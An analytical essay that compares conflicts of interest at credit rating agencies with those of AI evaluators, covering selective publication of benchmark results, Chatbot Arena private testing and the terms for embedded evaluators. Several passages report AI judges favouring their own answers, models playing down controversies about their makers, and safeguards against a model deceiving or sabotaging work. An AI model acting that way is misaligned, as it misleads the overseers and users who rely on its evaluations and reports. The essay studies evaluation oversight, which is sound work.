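The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, was more serious because SB 53 had by then taken effect. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and classified it as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently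 for long periods. It said its indirect tests and expert judgment showed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's interpretation was convenient, and the company explained it only when it released the model. But it gave a specific reason that outsiders could assess, and it is not clear that the interpretation led it to misjudge the danger. The case shows how a conflict of interest can influence decisions when a framework is vague. If the framework had listed the exact conditions for each safeguard, OpenAI would have had to follow them or openly break its own rule.

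Developers have also used their discretion to be stricter. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its next level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, so a developer that always followed its short-term financial interest would have waited. Both companies may also have wanted a reputation for caution.

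Griffin and Tang could calculate that 84% of adjustments were upward because they had the data for every CDO in their sample. No comparable count exists for AI developers' decisions. If a developer were equally likely to resolve a close call in either direction, five lenient decisions in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But five lenient decisions collected from news reports would be much weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because watchdogs look for lenient decisions and rarely complain about strict ones.

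## Whether leniency follows the money

Some of the issuers that paid for their ratings brought an agency much more business than others. If fees cause leniency, the agency should be most generous to its largest clients, whereas an honest mistake about house prices would have helped large and small clients alike.

### Turning a deal's ratings into one number

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, looked for this pattern in securities that banks built from mortgages and other loans between 1999 and 2011. Each tranche of a deal has its own letter grade, and averaging the letters doesn't make sense because the step from AA to A adds much less risk than the step from BBB to junk.

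They therefore converted the grades into interest rates. Using about 10,000 tranches, they estimated how much more interest investors demanded for each grade than for AAA, after allowing for factors such as the tranche's size, lifetime and date of issue. The extra interest was almost zero for AA, 0.26 percentage points for A, 0.78 for BBB and 2.61 for junk. They then averaged these figures across each deal, weighting each tranche by its size, so a lower average means better ratings.

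Suppose two agencies rate the same deal and disagree only about the bottom tranche. The figures below are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Tranche | Share of deal | Agency 1 | Agency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 80% | AAA (0) | AAA (0) |
| Middle | 10% | A (26.4) | A (26.4) |
| Bottom | 10% | BBB (78.0) | A (26.4) |
| Whole deal | 100% | 10.4 | 5.3 |

Agency 1's figure is close to the study's average of 10 basis points. Agency 2 grades a tenth of the debt more generously, which halves the figure.

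The agencies kept their fees private, so Efing and Hau measured how much each issuer mattered to an agency by adding up the face value of everything the issuer sold with that agency's rating in the six months before and after the deal. They called this shared business. An issuer's shared business often differs between agencies. Over the whole period, Bank of America brought S&P $157 billion of debt to rate and Fitch only $89 billion, though Royal Bank of Scotland brought each of them $164 billion.

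They had full data on 672 deals, most of which had ratings from more than one agency, and this gave them 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency. They estimated

log(deal rating) = β × log(shared business) + risk controls + fixed effects + noise

The risk controls include insurance, cash reserves, surplus collateral, the number of tranches, and the share of the debt that was at least 90 days overdue nine months after the deal closed. The fixed effects cover the issuer, the date, and the type and country of the debt.

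Efing and Hau estimated β at −0.285, with a standard error of 0.083, so more shared business was associated with better ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business is 1.44 on the logarithmic scale, or about four times as much business. Multiplying 1.44 by 0.285 gives 0.41, which they report as an improvement of 41% on the average deal rating, or 4 basis points. Reading a change in logarithms as a percentage exaggerates large changes, and the exact conversion is about 34%. On the median deal of $1.18 billion, 4 basis points come to about $470,000 a year in interest, if investors took the ratings at face value.

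### What the fixed effects leave open

A well-run bank might get good ratings and also sell a lot of debt without any favouritism. The issuer fixed effects remove that explanation by controlling for everything about an issuer that stays constant, such as its reputation and skill. Without them, β was only −0.195, so the link between business and ratings got stronger when Efing and Hau compared each issuer with itself. If good issuers were producing the link, it would have weakened. Adding fixed effects for the agencies barely changed the result.

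Issuer fixed effects do not control for changes in an issuer over time. If a bank's mortgages improved in a busy year, the bank would get better ratings and do more business with every agency. Adding a fixed effect for each deal would solve this by comparing only agencies that rated the same deal, but the main regression relies on its risk controls instead.

An agency might also learn more about a bank it works with often. That would make its ratings more accurate, but more favourable only if what it learned was usually good. A simpler comparison in the same study suggests it wasn't. On average, Moody's rated 74% of a deal AAA for its top 10% of clients, compared with 67% for all clients, even though more of the debt behind the top clients' deals was overdue.

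The favour shown to bigger clients also grew with the complexity of the deal. The study's estimate of β was about zero for deals with one tranche, −0.29 for deals with five and −0.64 for deals with ten. Complex deals leave more to the analyst's judgment, so this pattern is consistent with conflicts of interest having more effect where methods are vague. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, β was −0.47, compared with −0.17 before. Analysts may well have made their worst honest mistakes about mortgages in those years too, but that doesn't explain why an agency's bigger clients benefited more.

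The study is weaker evidence about the 2008 financial crisis than its dates suggest. Of the 672 deals, 620 were European, and most securities in the wider data were backed by home loans rather than being CDOs. The study also measures only differences between clients, so β would have been zero if an agency had given every client the same undeserved AAA to keep their business.

### Fees, shareholders and the price of a downgrade

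He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, used an issuer's market share as their measure of the money at stake. They found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers, as they would if they suspected agencies of favouring those issuers. But investors could have had other reasons to distrust large issuers. Market share also changes slowly, which makes its effect hard to separate from those of an issuer's other characteristics.

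Baghai and Becker (2015) used data on actual payments in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*. In 2010 India's securities regulator began requiring rating agencies to publish the share of each issuer's payments that went to services other than ratings, such as consulting. Firms that bought these services had ratings about three notches better than other firms in their industries (a notch is one step, such as from A to A−). Most of that gap reflected the kind of firm that buys consulting. When Baghai and Becker compared different agencies' ratings of the same firm in the same year, the gap shrank to 0.3 notches.

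Larger payments went with better ratings, and the better ratings did not seem deserved. Among firms with the same rating, those that bought the extra services were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. This default test is the weaker part of the study because whether a firm defaults is the same fact for every agency that rates it, so the test has to compare different firms. Only two agencies revealed the amounts they received, one of them for just two years. The average firm that bought extra services provided only 0.05% of the agency's revenue. It is hard to see why an agency would risk its reputation for that, though the staff who handled the account may have cared about it much more.

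A rating agency's incentive to raise revenue can also grow without any change in who pays it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that after Moody's went public in 2000, its ratings became more favourable relative to S&P's, especially for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative about defaults. But the study covers one event at one company, so anything else that changed at Moody's around 2000 could have had the same effect.

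The flotation also gave Moody's large shareholders with investments of their own. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it from 2001 to 2010. In *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), the same three economists found that Moody's rated bonds from those shareholders' important holdings more favourably than S&P or Fitch did. Their earlier working paper, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), put the difference from S&P at 0.467 notches. When both agencies made the same downgrade to one of these bonds, Moody's was 71 days slower. The companies had no such advantage before the flotation, so the two investors probably had not just chosen companies that Moody's already rated favourably. A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, used a different method and also found inflated ratings for companies connected to Berkshire.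 The main gap in this evidence is that nothing directly shows how the shareholders' interests reached the analysts. If the result is right, an AI evaluator could be biased towards a developer that pays it nothing, because they share an investor.

Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year. Across many such loans, a downgrade that was one standard deviation more expensive for the client was 26% less likely in a given quarter.

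Borrower and lender set the price schedule when they sign the loan, so Herpfer and Maturana could compare times within the same loan when the next downgrade was expensive with times when it was cheap. Few of the other studies protect as well against the possibility that clients picked a lenient agency. However, the study measures the cost to the client, not the benefit to the agency, and an analyst might hesitate to hurt a struggling company without thinking about fees. But the agencies were more reluctant to downgrade when the client was potentially more profitable to them. Herpfer and Maturana concede that each of their tests could have another explanation, but think it improbable that one alternative explains them all.

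These studies have different weaknesses but find effects in the same direction, so it is hard to believe that money had no effect on ratings. The effects are modest, though, and half a notch is too small a difference to separate a sound AAA tranche from one that fails.

### The same regression for AI

An AI version of Efing and Hau's study would extend the double comparison to many evaluators, developers and tests:

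score(e, m, t) = quality(m, t) + habit(e, t) + b × payment(e, d) + c × setup(e, m, t) + noise

Here e is the evaluator, m is a model from developer d, and t is the test. Quality is a fixed effect for each model on each test, which absorbs both the truth and the common error. Habit is a fixed effect for each evaluator on each test. Payment is what the evaluator received from the developer in the year before the test, or 1 if it received anything and 0 if it didn't. Setup records differences in the harness, such as whether the evaluator used the developer's own. As before, a higher score is more favourable to the developer, and b is the effect of payment.

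This regression would probably need to give each evaluator its own slope, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues do for AI judges, because some spread their marks out more than others. Suppose evaluator B gives developer X 70 and developer Y 60, while A's scoring exaggerates differences and gives them 75 and 60. The double comparison makes A look 5 points too generous to X, although A would have done the same for any strong model. Strength and payment will often go together, because leading developers can best afford to hire evaluators. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate each judge's slope by comparing its marks with human ratings of the same answers.

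The regression needs several kinds of data:

- all payments from each developer to each evaluator, including credits, free computing, consulting and shares;
- the dates of each agreement, payment, test and publication;
- scores for the same version of the same model from at least two evaluators;
- scores from each paid evaluator for developers that don't pay it;
- the harness and computing budget for each test, and preferably the result for each question.

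It would also need many scores. Suppose luck and harness quirks typically move a score 5 points away from what the fixed effects predict, and half the scores come from evaluators with a payment from the developer. With N scores, the standard error of b is about 2 × 5/√N. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2 points requires a standard error of about 0.71, and therefore about 196 scores. The actual number would be higher because estimating the fixed effects uses up some of the data. For scale, Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA-Diamond covered eight models.

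No known published study has run this regression on real payments to AI evaluators. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) used a similar analysis to test whether the source of scientists' funding predicts which AI models they use. Papers with public funding were about 5 percentage points more likely to engage with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Credits were associated with less use of open models, but this result was not statistically significant when the analysis included only papers with complete country data. A researcher's choice of model is also not a judgment of how good or safe it is. The simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* contains no real fees, and its scenario of a fee-funded evaluator had only two runs with language models. Kalkar and colleagues call for research into when and why independent evaluators can be swayed, which suggests that they also consider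 the question unsettled.

### Which payments are public

The public statements of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and OpenAI mostly describe who takes money and on what terms. An analyst could use them to record whether each financial tie exists, but couldn't tell which developer was an evaluator's most valuable client or whether a payment came before or after a favourable result.

An evaluator's leniency may depend more on what a developer pays it for other services than on what it pays for testing. When Baghai and Becker included both total revenue and revenue from other services in their regression for India, only revenue from other services predicted better ratings. They suggest that consulting prices may be easier to adjust than rating fees, or that consulting is more profitable. Some AI evaluators also sell other services to developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that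 Scale AI, which supplies data to developers, ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both companies as customers. The paper proposes that such evaluators publish a statement of their financial incentives. A list of testing fees would omit sales of training data, which could easily be worth more.

The Indian rules show what useful disclosure could look like. Besides the figures for each issuer, an agency must publish its total income from rating and from other services every year, and name any client that provides at least 10% of its revenue. If AI evaluators published the same information, outsiders could at least rank each evaluator's clients by importance. The rules do not require exact amounts, and one Indian agency stopped volunteering more detailed figures after 2011, so researchers could not rely on voluntary disclosure for the missing detail.

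### Tests that developers publish

When a developer builds a benchmark, it pays for the questions and often reports the first scores. It could choose tasks that its models do well, or omit those they do badly. If this were common, a developer's models would usually rank first on its own benchmarks.

OpenAI's models have led some of its benchmarks but not others. Its o3 model scored highest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, at the benchmark's release. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of freelance programming jobs, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath as a sign that rich institutions use benchmarks for their own ends, yet Claude Fable 5 later led that benchmark's hardest tier.

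These counterexamples show that a developer's benchmark doesn't always favour its own models, but nobody seems to have counted how often it does. A count of first places would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI has often had one of the best models and would come first on many fair tests. The double comparison handles this better. If OpenAI's models rank higher on OpenAI's tests than on other organizations' tests of the same skill, and Anthropic's models rank higher on Anthropic's, the models' quality can't explain both differences.

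*SemVerBench* (2026) tests how well models understand the rules for matching software versions. Models from several companies wrote most of its questions, and no model did significantly better on questions from its own company's model. Gemini did significantly worse, scoring 70% on questions Gemini had written and 84% on those from other companies' models. With only 60 questions from each company, the test would have missed a small advantage. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own company's questions, and even that gap could have been chance.

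*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), however, found that a language model can be biased towards itself both when it writes a test and when it marks the answers, and that the two biases compound. A developer that uses its own model for both jobs could therefore produce a benchmark that favours that model without intending to.

### Favouritism without a fee

The earlier studies of AI judges showed that favouritism can occur with no money at stake. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) used eleven open models to mark a very large number of answers to questions about images. The models marked every answer, including their own, against a reference answer.

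To separate favouritism from good answers and general generosity, Teja and colleagues took each judge's average mark for each model, subtracted the model's average across all judges and the judge's average across all models, and added back the overall average:

favouritism = mark − model's average − judge's average + overall average

In the earlier table of four scores, evaluator A gave developer X 72. X's average was 69, A's average was 68.5 and the overall average was 66.5. The formula gives 72 − 69 − 68.5 + 66.5 = 1. The double comparison gave 4 because it measures the whole effect, while the formula gives a smaller number because A's generous score for X is also part of all three averages. This overlap matters much less in a larger table.

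All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average, or about 2.9 after allowing for the effect of a model's own mark on the averages. If each had been equally likely to favour itself or to be too harsh on itself, all eleven would favour themselves about once in 2,000 times. The smallest model favoured itself by 12.9 points. Judges' general generosity varied about as much as the models' ability.

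Some of this leniency may be honest error. A model that makes a mistake when answering may make the same mistake when marking. Human evaluators can have similar blind spots if they trained at the company they are testing or use its tools every day.

Clear marking criteria don't necessarily solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether an answer contained no commas. Some judges were still more likely to pass their own failed answers than those of other models. When GPT-5 marked computer code, it was about 20 times as likely to pass a failure of its own as one from an unrelated model, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, it gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges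 did, which is as large as the hypothetical effect of a fee in the earlier example. Two Llama models were harsher on their own answers on HealthBench, so self-preference is not universal either.

Leniency may have a financial cause even when the evaluator receives no fee. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them, and found that many do. The estimated bias was about six times as large for xAI's Grok 4.20 as for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and was not significantly different from zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The models have no income to protect, but the companies that trained them benefit from gentle coverage. The bias could come from deliberate training, from the text the models learned from, or from a side effect that nobody at the company noticed.

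### When the leniency comes first

A regression could also make it look as if payment causes leniency when developers are in fact hiring evaluators who were already lenient toward their models. Suppose an evaluator has always run every model in Claude Code, for reasons of its own. If Anthropic's models do unusually well there, Anthropic has a good reason to hire that evaluator. The regression would show that the evaluator gives its client higher scores than other evaluators do, although it never changed anything in return for the fee.

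The rating studies are exposed to this problem to different degrees. Efing and Hau got similar results when they counted only the business that an issuer brought in the months after a rating. An agency may have been generous in the hope of winning that business, or a bank may have returned to an agency because it liked the agency's honest opinion. Baghai and Becker found that past payments predicted current ratings better than current payments did, which suggests that the money often came first. They also point out that firms choosing lenient agencies as consultants would have had to pick the ones that underestimated their risk of default. They find that implausible but can't rule it out. It may be more plausible than they think, since a firm can look for a high rating without knowing that the agency is wrong.

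If the dates of payments are known, an analyst could compare an AI evaluator's scores from before and after a developer hired it. If evaluator A was already 4 points more generous to developer X than its treatment of other developers would predict, and remained so after X hired it, X probably chose A for its methods. If the difference was zero before the contract and 4 points afterwards, payment is a better explanation. A would have to use the same methods both times, or the analyst would have to allow for the change. Better access under the contract could also raise a score by making it more accurate.

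A difference in leniency that existed before the contract can still reflect a conflict of interest. An evaluator that hopes to be hired may soften its reports, and in a small field it will usually know who the likely clients are. An analyst could check whether the evaluator's leniency rose when a developer began looking for evaluators, but that would require records of approaches and failed bids as well as payments. Assigning evaluators to developers at random would avoid the problem.

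If developers choose evaluators whose methods suit them, the reports the public sees may be too favourable overall even if each one is honest. Cutting the fees would not help much if developers still chose the evaluators, because they could give the same evaluators access without paying them. Kalkar and colleagues recommend requiring companies to fund evaluations but not letting them choose who carries them out.

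## Choosing which evaluators and results are seen

Even if every evaluator is honest and treats all developers alike, a developer can get a flattering result by commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the best. The best result is usually partly due to luck, so the public sees a score that is too high.

### The best of several honest results

Suppose each evaluator's score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly the noise in a 200-question test. If the developer publishes the highest of n scores, that score is too high by 3 × e(n) points on average, where e(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

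| Results to choose from (n) | e(n) | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 points |

Most of the gain from selecting results comes from the first few. The second result adds 1.7 points, and the tenth adds only about 0.2. Critics can select results too. A campaigner who quotes only the lowest of five honest scores understates the true score by 3.5 points.

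The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp applied this idea to credit ratings in 2009. In their model, each agency reports its honest estimate, but published ratings are still inflated because issuers choose which ratings to show. The inflation is worse for complicated securities, on which honest agencies disagree more. Likewise, if the typical error in the table were 6 points instead of 3, the best of five would overstate by 7 points. A developer therefore gains more from selection when testing methods are immature.

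Errors that all the evaluators share don't add to the overstatement, because they raise or lower every score equally. If half the variance in the example came from a shared set of questions, the remaining error, which differs between evaluators, would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the best of five scores would overstate by 2.5 points.

Selection can also make honest evaluators look conflicted. Suppose developer X pays five evaluators and publishes only the best result, while unpaid evaluators publish everything. The paid evaluator whose result is published will seem about 3.5 points too generous to X, and anyone using the double comparison will mistake that for an effect of the fee. Selection could account for almost all of the 4-point estimate in the earlier example.

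Readers could correct for selection if they knew how many results there were. Someone who knows how noisy the test is and that a score is the best of five can subtract 3.5 points. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* cites a similar argument by Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt that selecting among ratings does no harm if issuers must disclose every rating they ask for.

### Shopping and catering

Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank that disliked an agency's preliminary rating could pay a small fee to break the contract, and investors would never hear of the rating. Economists call this rating shopping, and it can inflate the published ratings even when no agency's judgment is biased. Catering, by contrast, is a conflict of interest inside the agency, which relaxes its standards to match a more lenient rival because it fears losing business.

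Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a team at Moody's that rated CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one especially doubtful deal. The banker hired another agency and still got two AAA ratings. The banker was shopping for ratings, but an agency that loses a deal this way has a reason to cater to bankers next time.

In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang looked for ways to tell shopping from catering. If agencies kept to their standards and issuers only shopped, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than one with a single AAA, because the single rating may mean that the other agency refused. Investors seem to have thought so, since they demanded about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches that only one of these agencies had rated. A second rating was worth about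 $1.5 million to the issuer on a typical deal, three times the usual fee.

The investors were wrong, because among 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, those that both agencies had rated did worse. CDOs that only one of the agencies had rated had about 63% lower odds of an "event of default", which is a breach of conditions in the CDO's prospectus, such as a failure to pay interest in full. This estimate controls for the year, the type of debt and the interest rate.

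Shopping alone doesn't predict this result, but the result doesn't prove catering either, because only about 11% of the deals had a single rater. Issuers may also have sought second ratings mainly for their weakest deals, where investors needed the most reassurance.

The agencies' own assumptions are better evidence of catering. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang had detailed figures from both agencies for 716 CDOs. On average, the agencies' estimates differed by 30% for the probability of default and by 57% for how strongly defaults would occur together. In a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%, yet the agencies nearly always gave AAA to the same tranches. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upward by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's adjusted by about 3.5%. The agencies did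 not discuss their ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one of them how the other was likely to rate a deal.

Larger adjustments predicted more severe downgrades, as in Griffin and Tang's earlier study. This counts against the possibility that an honest committee moved towards a rival's view because both had noticed something that the model left out. When S&P had originally judged a deal's debts riskier than Moody's had, it also later downgraded the deal more than Moody's did. Catering would produce this pattern, because an agency that suppressed its doubts to win the business would return to them once the business was done.

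Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, reached a different result. Among about 30,000 securities, those with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as ratings shopping predicts. The difference was 13.8 points among AAA securities, but it was smaller and not significant in another version of the regression. These estimates depend on controls for the year and type of security. Without those controls, securities with more ratings were downgraded more often, at 12.8% for those with one rating, 16.2% for two and 21.8% for three.

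They also describe shopping among agencies that differ in method and not just in luck. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries would not tend to default together. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. Only S&P had rated 14 of those deals, probably because their issuers had chosen the agency with the most generous assumption.

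The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at the securities inside CDOs, not the CDOs' own tranches. Nearly all of their 1,836 securities with a single rating were ordinary mortgage or home-equity bonds, and only 35 were CDO tranches. Their data also stop before the worst downgrades. Issuers may well have shopped for ratings of mortgage bonds while the agencies catered to them on CDOs. Neither shopping nor catering accounts for the whole collapse, and Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame models that underestimated how many debts would default together.

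### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of possible selection in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points means the higher-scoring model should win about 64% of the votes, excluding ties, and a lead of 17 points means about 52%.

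Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard, and none from academic laboratories. They suspected that the practice was older. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Gemini model regained first place for Google the next day. Google was unlikely to have developed two leading models within a week, but it could have been testing several at once.

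Eight of *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. As an experiment, Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. It was, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from ordinary noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so publishing the better of two identical copies would gain a developer about 6 points on average.

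The two sides disagree much more about the gain from testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

The gain from picking the best version depends on how widely the versions' scores vary. For the best of ten to gain 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a standard deviation of only about 5, which is plausible if the versions are equally good and differ only by luck in the votes. Real versions also differ in quality. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that luck alone is unlikely to produce.

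Choosing a version that is really better doesn't distort the results. Suppose ten versions differ in true appeal with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds variation to their scores with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 34 points above the average version's true score, with about 27 points due to greater appeal and 7 due to luck. LMArena similarly argues that helping developers find their best model is good for everyone. But customers benefit only if the developer releases the version that earned the score, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the developer would.

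LMArena also argues that the luck soon disappears because new visitors keep voting. It does shrink, but perhaps more slowly than LMArena suggests. If a model enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and 11 points of luck, and the old votes still count, 2,000 new votes reduce the luck to 11 × 3,000/5,000, or 6.6 points, and 27,000 new votes reduce it to 1.1 points.

Testing several private versions may also give a developer an advantage that fresh votes would not remove, because each version collects visitors' requests that the developer can use for training. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, training on data from the leaderboard raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test, which has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, is weak evidence about the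 leaderboard itself. If training on such data makes a model better at pleasing the leaderboard's visitors than at other work, its leaderboard score will stay high, but its results on other tests will be less impressive.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to permanently publish every version's score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. LMArena denied giving anyone preferential treatment. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state the rule more clearly, mark models it had retired, and label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The label would come off after 2,000 new votes, when more than half of luck's effect on the score in the example above would remain.

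The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats the finding of 27 private versions, but its abstract doesn't name Meta. Under LMArena's promises, readers would know that selection might have affected a score. They would not have the other scores, or even the number of versions, which they need to estimate the size of the effect.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

Evaluations inside AI companies give developers other chances to choose which evaluators and results are seen, because outsiders can't repeat the evaluations. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Each company chose its evaluators, but the two companies' terms differ on what the public will see.

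Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto these assessments, though it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Readers will therefore hear most from METR. Its publishing rights are reassuring about its own work, but the public might not see a harsher conclusion from another evaluator.

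OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz also thought the pilot fell short of that promise, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's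 board will receive the full version of the report.

The rule about internal models is less suspicious than hiding a particular result would be, because both sides agreed to it before the tests began. But a model that behaves badly in testing is more likely to stay inside the company, so the published results will still tend to cover the better-behaved models. Those results may be accurate about the products customers use, but they would give too favourable a picture of the models OpenAI builds and uses itself.

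Delays can have a similar effect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessments in September, which include time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI may also ask its embedded evaluators for a delay. This is reasonable, since a report on a security hole can help attackers until the company closes it, but only unfavourable reports need such a delay. Suppose evaluators finish one report a month, half of them unfavourable, and each unfavourable report is delayed by three months. After a year the public will have seen six favourable reports and, on average, four or five unfavourable ones. A newer model may also replace the one in the report during those three months.

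Evaluators can offset some of these restrictions by saying what is missing. Transluce will list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. In its report on four developers in early 2026, METR stated that nothing the companies had removed, apart from exceptions marked in the text, was important to its conclusions. It could not say the same of its November assessment of Anthropic, where the company had removed most of the most informative evidence.

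*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving developers only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, so that nobody could remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. They would also say whether the missing material mattered and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A fixed timetable makes it harder to publish results selectively, because readers notice when a report doesn't appear.

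All these promises cover only what is missing from a published report, not assessments that end early or never lead to a report. If a developer commissioned five short assessments and only two evaluators published, a full account of the redactions in those two reports would not reveal the other three assessments. To reveal them, the developer would have to publish a list of every assessment it had begun, with the outcome of each. Outsiders can't make this list themselves if even the existence of an agreement is confidential, as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was at first.

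### Missing results and falling scores

When there is such a list, missing results are the most direct sign of selection. A missing result wasn't necessarily bad, since the evaluator may have run out of time or found a fault in its test. But if developers publish nearly all the favourable results and few of the others, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Without a list, an analyst can test the same model again. If the first score was the best of five, the new one should be about 3.5 points lower, because the luck that raised the first score usually won't recur. The effect of a fee or a lenient habit should remain if the same evaluator repeats the test on the same terms.

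| Cause of a flattering score | Same evaluator tests the model again | All the evaluator's results, published or not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published the luckiest result | The score falls | No bias |
| The developer chose a lenient evaluator | The score stays high | Equally lenient to all developers |
| The fee influenced the evaluator | The score stays high | More lenient to developers that pay |

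The last column requires the evaluator's unpublished results, because the published ones alone can make an honest evaluator look lenient to its clients.

A single retest is weak evidence of selection. The second score has its own error of 3 points, so the difference between it and the best of five has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, which is as large as the expected fall. An analyst would need to retest about nine such scores to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The retests would also have to use exactly the same version of each model, because a score could fall without any selection if the developer released a weaker version than the one it first tested, as OpenAI apparently did with o3.

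## Errors on new and on established capabilities

Testing a model again can't reveal an error that every evaluator repeats. One way to look for such errors is to compare evaluators' records on new and established kinds of product. If a rating agency is accurate about company bonds, which it has graded for decades, and wrong only about a product that banks invented recently, its methods seem a more likely cause than a conflict of interest, because issuers pay for both ratings.

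But rating a new product also depends more on the analyst's judgment, so a fee can more easily influence the rating. Efing and Hau found, for example, that rating agencies favoured large clients most on complex deals. Agencies may also earn more from rating new products. Errors on new products therefore need closer examination before they count as evidence of either honest error or a conflict of interest.

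### Default rates by type of debt

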